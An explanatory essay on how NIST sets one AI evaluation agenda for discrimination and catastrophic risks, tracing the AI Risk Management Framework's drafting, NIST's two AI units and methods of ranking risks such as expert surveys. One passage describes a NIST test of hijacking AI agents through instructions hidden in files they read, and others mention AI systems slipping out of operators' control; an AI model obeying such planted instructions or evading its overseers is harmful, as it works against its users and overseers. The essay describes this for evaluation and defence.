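# Setting one evaluation agenda for both AI discrimination and catastrophic AI risks

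## Two kinds of harm and one standards body

A standards body develops common ways to measure, test and describe things, so that buyers and makers who never meet can mean the same thing by a kilogram or a fire rating. The main public standards body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, supply reference materials to laboratories, run time services and publish guidance on computer security. They also work on artificial intelligence. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that had its present title by the end of September 2026, describes that work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the spread of good practice.

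People come to such a body with different fears about AI. Some worry that it treats people unfairly when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Others worry that it could help someone kill a great many people, or slip out of human control. The agency has to set an evaluation agenda, which covers what it will measure, in what order, with what money and staff, and what it will publish. Researchers have argued for years over whether one agenda can address both fears or whether attention to one detracts from the other.

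### Measuring without regulating

NIST cannot ban an AI system, license one or fine its maker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national safety standards. For AI companies, both government testing and following the government's guidelines are voluntary.

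NIST's influence depends on other people using its work, which is one reason it has to consider what its various audiences ask for. A company may adopt a NIST guideline because its customers request it. Government buyers can also use test results. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase.

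An AI evaluation tests a system by a stated method and produces a result that other people can inspect or compare. For example, staff at the NIST unit that tests advanced models ("the centre") wanted to know how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks for a user, by hiding instructions in the material the agent reads. According to a March briefing by NIST (2026), they built a replica of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files and data points, and ran their attacks there. The people who design any evaluation choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the score that counts as bad, and those choices affect whose question it answers.

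### The two harms

Discrimination harm is harm from an AI system that treats people worse, or works worse for them, because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Suppose an employer buys software to sort job applications, and its developers trained it on the firm's past hires, who were mostly young. The software may mark down a long work history or an old graduation date, even if it never reads a date of birth. If 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people over 55 apply with similar qualifications, it might pass 300 of the younger applicants to interview and 120 of the older ones. A rejected 60-year-old cannot tell from the letter whether age played a part. The pattern appears only when someone compares the groups, which is called a disparity test.

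Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Suppose a person with no training in hacking wants to shut down a region's electricity supply. A model finds a weakness in the grid operator's software, writes the attack and corrects it when it fails. A tester wants to know the uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the tools they already had. If the same novice could have done it with a search engine, the model has added little. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, when the system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it.

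A tester who can get the employer's file of past decisions can look for the disparity there. The blackout has no such file, and waiting for one would mean letting the harm happen, so the tester has to measure a dangerous ability before anyone has used it. It would still be a mistake to label the two harms "near-term" and "long-term". *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to both labels because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and failures of control may do serious damage within a decade. It also objects to the usual meaning of "safety", because a person whom the police wrongly single out on the advice of a biased system has a safety problem too.

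The same general-purpose model can discriminate when it sorts job applications and can also help an intruder break into a computer system. This is the simplest argument for having one public body examine both kinds of harm.

### Who wants what measured

Civil rights groups and fairness researchers, one constituency for the agenda, want to know who loses out and by how much. They need results broken down by group, preferably from real use, because a hiring tool that does well in a laboratory may do badly with a particular firm's applicants. According to Bristow and colleagues, this camp is commonly portrayed as believing that AI reflects and amplifies existing prejudices and inequalities. If that is right, testing the model alone will miss much of the cause of the harm.

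AI safety researchers want to know the worst that a model could do, and whether its developers would notice and be able to stop it, so they press for access to models. In February 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advised NIST on testing powerful general models. IAPS (2024) argued that outside auditors need enough access, independence, expertise and resources to examine such models properly, and that developers should keep plans for responding to incidents.

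Security agencies share the interest in dangerous abilities but think more about what a hostile state or a criminal could do with an American model, and what a Chinese model might do to its American users. Several of them already work with the centre, which chairs a taskforce on national security testing. NIST's March briefing listed the taskforce's members as including the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Security agencies are also more comfortable with secrecy than the other constituencies. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security, which *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) summarised the same day. Under the resulting scheme, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA is to use a secret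 benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models, the most capable of their time. A secret test may suit a security agency very well, but a job applicant can't use it to challenge a decision.

Companies want predictable tests. A developer that sells one model to a bank, a hospital and a ministry would rather satisfy one known set of tests than three that overlap and conflict. It also has reasons to want a friendly and competent tester. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements with the centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In the partnerships that NIST describes, the centre gets privileged access to models before and after release, and permission to try to break their safeguards. It shares the results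 in confidence, so the developer can fix a fault without making it public. Civil rights groups and outside researchers would often prefer to read the results themselves.

These constituencies are less separate than they can be made to sound. Their best-known quarrel followed an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who work on present harms replied that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to damage the industry was already doing. Bristow and colleagues start from this exchange and argue that the caricature of two hostile camps is false. They find that both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take responsibility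 seriously, and support many of the same policies. Plenty of people agree with parts of each side, but the evidence comes from the published debate, not a survey, so it can't show how many.

The remaining disagreement is about both probability and values. People in the safety camp generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in the fairness camp think this is negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Bristow and colleagues find that the safety side holds mainly utilitarian values, which count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while the fairness side puts first those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Better evaluations could in principle narrow the disagreement over probability, but they would leave the disagreement over values about where it was, so a standards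 body cannot expect to settle the whole dispute through measurement.

### Two units inside NIST

NIST divides its AI work mainly between two units. The older is the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which wrote the agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. ITL deals with AI broadly, as organisations of all kinds build and use it. In the March briefing, NIST listed its focus areas as better measurement of trustworthiness, resources that help people decide how to use AI, American leadership in technical standards, and new applications. One of its programmes, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, helps organisations evaluate their own systems and judge the good and bad effects of deploying them. Another tests generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or code) and includes work on deepfakes.

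The centre concentrates on the most advanced models. Its staff run automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and work with other agencies to test for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities. They also evaluate new Chinese models soon after release and write guidance for other evaluators. One draft, on how to measure uplift, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

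The units are separate, but they are meant to work together. When the centre was renamed, NIST (2025) said it would stay inside the agency and collaborate regularly with ITL's AI programmes. NIST has since planned a workshop on AI incidents and intends the results to inform both units' guidelines.

The centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government announced at a summit in Britain in November 2023, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White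 House* used on 12 October 2026.

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" or "SI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI. The official term therefore covers an ordinary hiring tool, although "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

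The published duties only partly match the apparent division of work, in which ITL handles discrimination and the centre handles catastrophic risks. None of the focus areas that NIST listed for either unit in March 2026 mentions discrimination by name, though "trustworthiness" could include it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties and directs its national security testing towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not mention loss of human control, which many safety researchers fear most. It does include serving as industry's main point of contact in the government and opposing foreign rules that the United States considers burdensome. These duties match the priorities of security agencies and companies much more closely than those of civil rights groups.

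### The decisions to be made

Any public body that takes on both harms faces much the same decisions. It must decide whether to use one framework, vocabulary and procedure for both a biased shortlist and a regional blackout, or to keep two sets. It must rank the risks, although discrimination is documented in case files and catastrophic risk is largely forecast. Then it must design the tests and work out which methods can serve for both, so that it does not repeat the same statistical work.

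Work on one risk can crowd out work on the other when they share money and staff, meaning that one shrinks because the other grows, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The centre has little to divide, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. Someone must also choose between a single unit with both jobs, two units within one organisation, as at NIST, and separate bodies. The agenda also has to survive a change of government, which is hard when a minister can rename the office by announcement. A bill that the House of Representatives' science committee advanced in June 2026 would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

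## Writing one framework for both: NIST from 2020 to 2024

### What Congress asked for

The AI RMF began with Section 5301 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The section, in force since 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. It appears in the U.S. Code under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* and names twelve properties that the framework must define, including safety, fairness, bias, privacy, security and robustness. Congress listed all twelve in one sentence, in no evident order of importance, and left the list open to additions.

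Elsewhere, the section treats the two harms unequally. It opens with four duties for NIST, one of which is to support standards for testing training data and applications for bias. None of the four mentions weapons, mass deaths or loss of control. The closest provision lists research that NIST's director "may" support, including work on the safety, security and control of AI systems. So when drafting began, a civil rights group could cite a specific duty, while anyone worried about catastrophe had to argue from the broad word "safety".

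### Two years of drafting

NIST started by publishing a request for information in July 2021 (NIST, 2021), and later moved the deadline from August to mid-September. Officials were already giving different reasons for the project. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said it would help American firms compete, while Lynne Parker, who directed the White House's AI initiative office, spoke of serving all people equitably. The first workshop followed in October.

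In December 2021, NIST released a concept paper for comment that dealt with catastrophe more directly than the finished framework does. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) quotes the concept paper as recommending attention to "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" and to the alignment of ever more powerful systems, meaning that they behave as their designers intend. The risk section of version 1.0 has no counterpart to either.

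NIST released the first draft of the framework on 17 March 2022 and asked commenters whether it covered AI risks appropriately (NIST, 2022). That week it also released SP 1270, a separate publication on bias in AI. The second workshop, at the end of the month, had two days on the framework as a whole and a third day on harmful bias, but no day specifically on catastrophic risk.

NIST released a second draft in August and held a third workshop in October. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 entries. The commenters included Google, Visa, Northrop Grumman, DeepMind, the Innocence Project, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and many private individuals. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to its *AI RMF Development* (2021), a few weeks after the statutory deadline.

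### What each side asked for

Barrett and his co-authors at UC Berkeley made the most detailed case for covering catastrophic risk. They had commented at every earlier stage. They believed NIST was open to the subject but had few people to write about it, so they set out to draft the guidance themselves. They tested each proposal against criteria that included low cost to users and usefulness to NIST in meeting its legal mandate, which included fairness and bias.

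They wanted organisations to look for possible misuses of a system as well as its intended use, and to consider whether an impact might reach the whole of society when rating its severity. Their rating scale closely follows one that NIST already used for computer security. They asked for guidance on human rights harms and on reporting incidents. For a later edition, they wanted a separate version of the framework, called a profile, adapted to general-purpose models.

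Barrett and colleagues also argued that the two harms overlap. Catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people, and small harms can add up to a very large one when the same flaw affects many people. For example, if half of a country's employers screen applicants with the same model, a 60-year-old who is marked down at one firm will also be marked down at the others that use it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) made nearly the same point out of concern about discrimination. Its *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) warned that a tool could look harmless while few people used it and become dangerous as its market share grew. It also warned that several tools trained on the same data might all be biased against the same groups, leaving those groups without an alternative. Both constituencies had reason to measure this type of failure, though neither submission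 presents it as common ground.

Most of the ACLU's other requests concerned power and context. It wanted the people affected by AI to share in decisions, whereas NIST's draft gave them a "consultative" role. It objected that a voluntary framework leaves companies to judge products they hope to profit from. It also asked NIST to say more about when organisations should not use AI at all. In one of its examples, it could be cheaper not to build a system for catching fraudulent benefit claims, because the system might cost millions to build, millions more to audit, and then millions in payments to people who had wrongly lost their benefits.

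Responses from two other rights groups show how far the framework could satisfy this side. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, welcomed the second draft's wider coverage of risks to racial equity and to people affected by automated decisions, but pressed for meaningful accountability (EPIC, 2022). LDF, a civil rights law organisation, wanted NIST to state outright that algorithmic discrimination is unlawful. Such a statement would have been hard to reconcile with NIST's description of the framework, in the second draft, as neutral between legal systems.

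Barrett and colleagues report that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's technology centre asked what companies should do when they cannot measure a risk, and wanted an answer that did not hold back innovation. That question matters most for catastrophic risk, where there are no past decisions to check.

### From the second draft to the final text

Comparing the second draft with version 1.0 is the clearest way to see who got what. The draft wording comes from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and the final wording comes mainly from its *Framing Risk* (2023) and *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023).

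| Point | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI | "fair and bias is managed", third of seven | "fair with harmful bias managed", last of seven |
| When to stop work on a system | "in some cases" of "the highest risk" | "in cases" of "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Harm that is about to happen | "negative impacts are imminent" | "significant negative impacts are imminent" |
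| Catastrophe | "catastrophic risks are present" | "catastrophic risks are present" |
| When work may resume | once risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | once risks are "sufficiently managed" |

The word "harmful" narrows the wording slightly because bias is not always bad, as the second draft had already noted. A statistician would agree, since any predictive model has to treat some cases differently from others. A commenter from Avanade, a consultancy, objected that "bias is managed" in the NIST draft describes something people do to a system and so cannot be a characteristic of it. NIST kept the construction. It also distinguished fairness from bias. In the draft's example, a system's predictions may be fairly well balanced between demographic groups while people with disabilities still cannot use it.

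Fairness moved from third place to last, but NIST attached no meaning to the order. The second draft's comparison of NIST's terms with those of other policy documents is more informative. "Safe" had a close match in every document, but the nearest match for fairness in a US executive order on federal agencies' use of AI was "lawful and respectful of our Nation's values", which can mean different things to different governments.

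NIST made its advice to stop development firmer in some ways and looser in others. The final text replaces "in some cases" with the firmer "in cases". It also replaces the draft's reference to the highest risk, which is relative because some risk is always the highest, with an unacceptable level, which is a threshold, though NIST does not say where it lies. Adding "significant" means that harm that has not yet happened must be more serious to meet the test. "Managed" is looser than the draft's "mitigated", because in the framework's vocabulary an organisation may manage a risk by transferring it to someone else or accepting it.

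Both sides had written to NIST about this sentence. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) asked the agency to keep it, noting that NIST's computer security guidance already had a category for a "catastrophic adverse effect". The ACLU thought the sentence made ending a project look drastic, when an organisation might reasonably drop a system for being slightly more harmful or more opaque than a simpler alternative. It also asked how anyone would decide which risks were highest. The two positions are compatible, since the ACLU did not object to the mention of catastrophe and wanted organisations to stop much sooner, for ordinary reasons. NIST's final wording partly serves both groups, because "severe harms are actually occurring" can describe a discriminatory system in use.

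NIST's final text also matches other requests from the Berkeley group. The group proposed a new opening for a sentence on emergent risks, and NIST's final sentence begins in almost exactly those words, which is good evidence of influence. The group probably influenced the other matching passages too, but this is less certain because other commenters may have asked for the same things.

The group wanted NIST to refer to a system's "purposes", because a general model has many, and to have organisations look for both beneficial uses and misuses beyond those they intended. The final wording, reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), uses the plural and includes beneficial uses, but the same line does not mention misuse, which was the part that mattered for catastrophic risk.

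NIST compromised on measurement. In the second draft, it told organisations to measure the most significant risks, and the Berkeley group feared they would ignore the others. In version 1.0, it told them to choose measurements for all the risks they had listed, starting with the most significant, and to record whatever they could not measure. This last instruction also partly addresses the Chamber of Commerce's question.

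The ACLU's gains are harder to find. It had asked NIST to give a central place to a warning about the false assumption that AI systems work, and work well, in every setting. NIST moved the warning from the draft's appendix to the main discussion of risk, but left out the draft's point that the damage can fall mostly on historically excluded groups. Version 1.0 also gained a line on procedures for safely retiring systems. The final text asks for "robust engagement", which is much less than a share in decisions.

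### How the text avoids a ranking

Version 1.0 gives every organisation the same four functions, which NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists as govern, map, measure and manage. To govern is to assign responsibility and set policy. To map is to work out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. To measure is to assess those risks, and to manage is to decide what to do about them. The steps are the same whatever the harm, so an employer can apply them to a hiring tool and a developer can apply them to a model that might help an intruder attack a power grid.

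NIST's definition of risk is equally broad. It treats risk as some function of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. It doesn't specify that the two are multiplied, though people often read it that way. The harm may fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the planet, so the definition covers both a biased shortlist and a regional blackout.

Including both kinds of risk in one framework is easier than comparing them. The biased hiring tool described earlier deprives older applicants of about 180 interviews, and that harm is close to certain. Suppose a model adds a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is a hundredth of a death. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, and even a perfect measurement would not settle how many lost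 interviews weigh as much as one death. NIST acknowledges part of this problem when it warns that failure to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

NIST does not set a limit on acceptable risk. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and says that tolerance depends on the setting, the law and the organisation's priorities. Where no established guideline exists, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance of their own. It acknowledges that the framework may not yet be usable where people cannot agree on what is tolerable.

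The ACLU had objected to this approach in the draft because society contains groups with competing needs, and the people who decide to use a tool are often not the ones who face the greater risk from it. An employer can decide how much age bias to tolerate, for example, but rejected applicants bear the bias. The objection applies even more strongly to catastrophic risks, since a company that releases a dangerous model accepts a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of it. People concerned about discrimination and people concerned about catastrophe therefore both had reason to want a limit on risk set from outside the organization.

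NIST also leaves the ranking of risks to the user. Each organisation should give the most urgent attention to the risks it "determines to be highest". NIST suggests a higher starting priority for systems that use sensitive personal data or whose outputs affect people, and a lower one for systems that deal only with other computers and use no sensitive data. This favours work on discrimination. An agent that searches networks for weak points could start near the bottom of the list, although NIST adds that systems with no human users can still have consequences for safety and society. The advice on stopping counters this bias because it mentions catastrophic risk directly.

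NIST also did not let one good quality excuse the lack of another. The final text calls "highly secure but unfair systems" undesirable, as well as accurate but opaque ones. So a model that passes every test for dangerous abilities can still fail on fairness. The framework does not specify what an organisation should do if it can fix only one of these problems.

### Agreement without shared reasons

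Legal scholars call this kind of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which the parties agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrowed the idea from constitutional law and applied it to the split between people who worry about present AI and those who worry about future AI. The method suits cases where the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with achievements that include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

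Stix and Maas had a political reason for recommending it. Policymakers who hear experts quarrel in public may start to treat them as competing interest groups. Stix and Maas think something similar happened to nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a polarised debate between two prominent scientists came to stand for the whole field. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to concrete policy goals and so helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 treaty. These three or four historical sketches, chosen to illustrate a point, make the strategy plausible but cannot prove that unity works.

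The AI RMF fits Stix and Maas's description well, although they wrote before NIST started drafting it. Congress had set a deadline, and the disputes over how likely catastrophe is and whose interests come first were not going to end within two years. NIST obtained a shared vocabulary and procedure, and an acknowledgement that both harms belong in the same document. A civil rights lawyer and a researcher who fears loss of control can both tell a company to map its risks and write down the results.

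Stix and Maas see three weaknesses in such agreements that help to show whether the framework has settled the conflict or postponed it. One is vagueness. They contrast a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything, with a certification scheme that names specific safety tests, which people can act on. They call an agreement that stops at such principles the worst of both worlds, because it hides the disagreement and changes no behaviour. The AI RMF falls between the two: it is fairly concrete about what to document and who should be responsible, but nearly as vague as the principle about how much bias or danger is too much.

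The Berkeley group's later work supports this reading. In their 2025 profile, Barrett and colleagues use NIST's advice on stopping as an example of a limit on unacceptable risk, and tell developers to set the thresholds that NIST left unspecified. Their list of factors that could make a harm significant, severe or catastrophic includes "correlated bias and discrimination" as well as weapons and loss of control. So the common text did give people working on catastrophic risks a way to take up discrimination, though outsiders had to add the detail two years later.

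The second weakness is that these agreements are brittle. People who agree without common reasons may not know where their agreement ends, and it can break when circumstances change. Version 1.0 asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk, and in 2025 the White House told NIST to remove such references. Stix and Maas also describe these agreements as stopgaps, which can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy.

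On balance, the AI RMF settled the vocabulary but postponed the ranking of risks. That may be acceptable for its users, because a bank and a hospital have different risks and should probably rank them differently. It was less useful to NIST itself, because an agency that tests AI systems has to choose which tests to build first, and a framework that leaves the ranking to each organisation doesn't help it choose.

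### Executive Order 14110 and a second unit

That choice became pressing on 30 October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave NIST a long list of tasks with deadlines. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments* responds to the agency's request for advice on three sections of the order at once.

The tasks covered both kinds of harm. Holistic AI, an AI governance company, notes that the order called for a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. That companion had to cover bias as well as other risks. The order also required NIST to create guidance for evaluating AI capabilities that could cause harm, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Much of this guidance concerned "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security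 or public health.

Within days of the order the government also announced AISI, which gave NIST a second AI unit alongside ITL.

In July 2024 NIST published the companion, the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and lists them alphabetically, though a reader could easily mistake the order for a ranking. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons comes first because its abbreviation, CBRN, precedes "confabulation", the profile's term for confident falsehoods. Harmful bias comes sixth, after environmental impacts.

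Some companies wanted the profile to distinguish more between risks. In June comments on the draft, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group, recommended building a risk-based assessment into the profile and using the AI RMF's approach to identify risks. It observed that many of the proposed actions suited foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, but were less relevant to other generative systems. Like the framework before it, the profile was broad partly because it left users to decide which risks and actions applied to them.

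AISI took a different approach. Its first major guidance was NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had commented on the initial draft by September. The title limits the subject to deliberate harm involving certain models, which excludes most discrimination. A recruiter who buys a biased screening tool and uses it as the seller intended is not misusing it, and the tool might not contain a dual-use model.

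There was a good case for making AI 800-1 a narrower document. Barrett and colleagues had complained that the AI RMF mentioned catastrophic risk as a challenge but gave little detailed guidance on it, and a text meant to suit every hospital and bank can hardly explain how to stop a model from helping to make a weapon. NIST had already published specialised guidance on discrimination, SP 1270, more than two years before AI 800-1, and issuing separate documents had not visibly harmed the common framework.

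The separate unit made the larger difference. A developer who consulted the AI RMF about security also read that a secure but unfair system is undesirable, but one who used only AISI's misuse guidance could follow all of it without testing for bias. NIST could also no longer say that it left all ranking to others, because it now had an institute for advanced models and no equivalent for discrimination. None of this proves that work on advanced models crowded out work on discrimination. The profile that covers harmful bias came out in the same summer, and Congress's instruction to support standards for bias testing still stood. But the two kinds of work now had different staff, readers and supporters in government, and a minister could enlarge, rename or close one without affecting the other.

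## Ranking risks that differ in kind

The AI RMF left the ranking of risks to its users, so NIST needed another way to decide which tests its own staff would build. A public body can compare a common, documented harm with a rare or unprecedented one in several ways, which often produce different rankings. It can multiply probability by severity, ask experts, convene a panel to deliberate, or treat some legal rights as limits. It can also set aside the size of the risks and compare what each test programme would achieve.

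### Probability times severity

The textbook method is to estimate how likely a harm is in a given period, put a value on the damage it would do, and multiply the two to get the expected harm.

In a hypothetical country, AI discrimination costs $2 billion a year, and an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If the probability of catastrophe in any one year is *p*, its expected cost is $100 billion × *p* a year. Catastrophe therefore ranks above discrimination only if *p* is more than 2%.

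The main advantage of this method is that it shows what a person must believe to prefer one ranking to the other. Two officials who seem to have opposite values may discover that one thinks *p* is 1% and the other thinks it is 3%. The method also keeps a harm on the list even if that harm has never happened.

*p* is hard to estimate. Even people working on the same machine can disagree enormously about how likely it is to fail. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. In the illustrative case, a disagreement that wide would put the expected cost of catastrophe anywhere from $1 million to $1 billion a year.

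Price replies that contested probabilities are normal in risk management and unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. That is true, and it supports using the calculation to test assumptions, but it does not make the resulting ranking reliable.

Measuring both kinds of risk in dollars also causes problems. An analyst who values a lost interview by the salary of the job will count a cleaner's loss as smaller than a lawyer's. The total is also the same whether the $2 billion loss is spread across everyone or falls mostly on applicants over 55, and that difference is what a civil rights group cares about. A loss of $100 billion once in fifty years averages $2 billion a year, but a country can adjust to a steady loss in ways it can't adjust to a sudden one, and some catastrophes would leave no survivors.

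### Asking the experts

When an agency has no record from which to calculate a probability, it can ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to the most senior person.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks, including discrimination and dangerous capabilities. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, policymakers, academics and risk managers at large companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia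 paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

Each expert rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years, and they did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, without new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept that description short on purpose, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

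The five levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
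| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains beside its results chart that the experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Its *Severity × Likelihood* shows how the points became a single score, which is the average of the levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighted by the probability of each. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic scores 2.55.

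These are the five risks with the highest scores, with unfair discrimination added for comparison.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | The same, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
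| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Unfair discrimination | 3.44 at most | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |

The ranges for discrimination follow from what Saeri and colleagues report about all 24 risks. Discrimination is not among the five most severe, so its severity score cannot exceed that of false information, which came fifth. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The chance for discrimination must therefore lie between 5% and 10%, compared with 12% for dangerous capabilities. MIT's interactive chart, *AI Priority Risk View*, plots the exact figure for each risk.

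This gap is probably smaller than most people on either side of the argument would expect. The panel gave discrimination a serious chance of becoming a disaster within five years. The estimates are also uncertain. Under business as usual, the 95% interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, so there is no real basis for ranking one above the other.

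The severity level for discrimination depends on which cost estimate one uses, and on whether one adds up the years or judges each event separately. One expert who rated discrimination wrote that accidental bias in recruitment, personnel decisions, insurance and loans was sure to cost more than $2 billion a year. Over five years that is more than $10 billion, which falls in a gap in the scale, since "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The same expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost under $20 billion a year, which would come to $100 billion over five years and count as catastrophic.

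The other expert put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and 0% on catastrophic harm. This gives a score of 3.3, only 0.19 below the score of the most severe risk on the list. A five-point scale compresses differences in harm, because moving from level 4 to level 5 adds one point whether the extra harm is a million deaths or a billion.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at each level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The gap arose when they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year. They also say that some people may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social change, which would tend to favour catastrophic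 risks over discrimination.

The probabilities are also open to doubt. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk who had no record of accurate forecasting, and research on long-range forecasts has found that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may also be unusually worried about them. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for an event that causes at least 800 million deaths rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as summaries of what experts believe, and say their 10% line is only a convenient reference point.

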